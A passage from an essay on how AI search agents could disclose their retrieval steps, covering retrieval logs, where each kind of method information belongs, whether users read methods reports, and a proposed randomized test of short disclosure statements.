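Storing the log takes little space. If the agent in the earlier example opened 13 pages of 100 kilobytes each, they would take up about 1.3 megabytes, and a million such logs would fit on one large hard drive. Privacy may be a greater concern, since a log can reveal that somebody has an illness or a legal problem. Developers would need to restrict who can read the logs and let users delete them, which would make some answers impossible to audit.

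Different kinds of information also belong in different places.

| Information | Where to put it | When to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, search tool, usual cut-offs and test results | Product documentation | Once for each version |
| Queries, results, pages opened and times | Retrieval log | For every answer, with access on request |
| What the agent searched, how much it read and which checks it skipped | Beside the answer | Whenever the answer relies on a search |
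| Selection criteria, exclusions and risk-of-bias ratings | Full methods report | When somebody may base an important decision on the answer |

With this arrangement, the agent does not have to judge the stakes perfectly. If it treats a serious question as a casual one, the user can ask for the full methods report afterwards. But the software can only report steps the agent took, so if the agent never assessed risk of bias, the user would have to ask it to do so.

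### What readers use

Long reports are useful only if people read them. The survey that Balogun and colleagues cite suggests that many doctors read little beyond the abstract, and people who ask an assistant about mattress covers are unlikely to read more.

A published review can benefit from disclosure even if most readers skip the methods, because one attentive reader can find a mistake and tell the others, as Gøtzsche did with the analysis of citation bias. A private AI answer usually has only one reader. If that person ignores the methods report, nobody else will check it unless the developer or an outside auditor examines a sample of logs. The case for showing every user a full report is therefore weaker than it is for journal readers.

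Detail can also make weak work look careful. A flow diagram might impress users the way extra citations seemed to impress voters in Search Arena. A user who sees that an agent "identified 1,026 records" may think it searched thoroughly, although the number is only a count of the results the software collected. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether flow diagrams have this effect.

The opposite risk is that an answer with no information about its sources misleads people even more. But a small study of researchers, summarised in the AI Search Evidence Wiki, found that unclear sources and confident wording prompted them to check the original documents, and that their trust depended on the context. A neat methods report could make them less likely to check. Researchers are trained to check sources, though, and ordinary users might simply believe the confident answer.

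Professional users seem to want evidence of performance most of all. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce systematic reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, but they frequently abandoned the tools. The biggest barrier was not knowing enough about how well a given tool performed. A test showing that the tool usually finds, say, 11 of 12 known trials on a question would have helped them judge this, whereas a longer account of one search would not.

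For an ordinary answer, two sentences beside the text may be enough: "This answer uses 8 of the 75 results from a web search, and 60 were never opened. The AI did not search a medical database or assess the quality of the trials." Software could fill in the numbers from the log.

Even a short statement could fail if people skip or misunderstand it. Developers could test this by giving users answers about mattress covers, some based on a fair selection of trials and others on a slanted one. They would randomly assign each user to see no statement about the search, the two sentences, or a full methods report. The main outcome would be whether the statement helps users tell the fair answers from the slanted ones. If the full report increased users' trust in both kinds equally, it would be worse than showing nothing.
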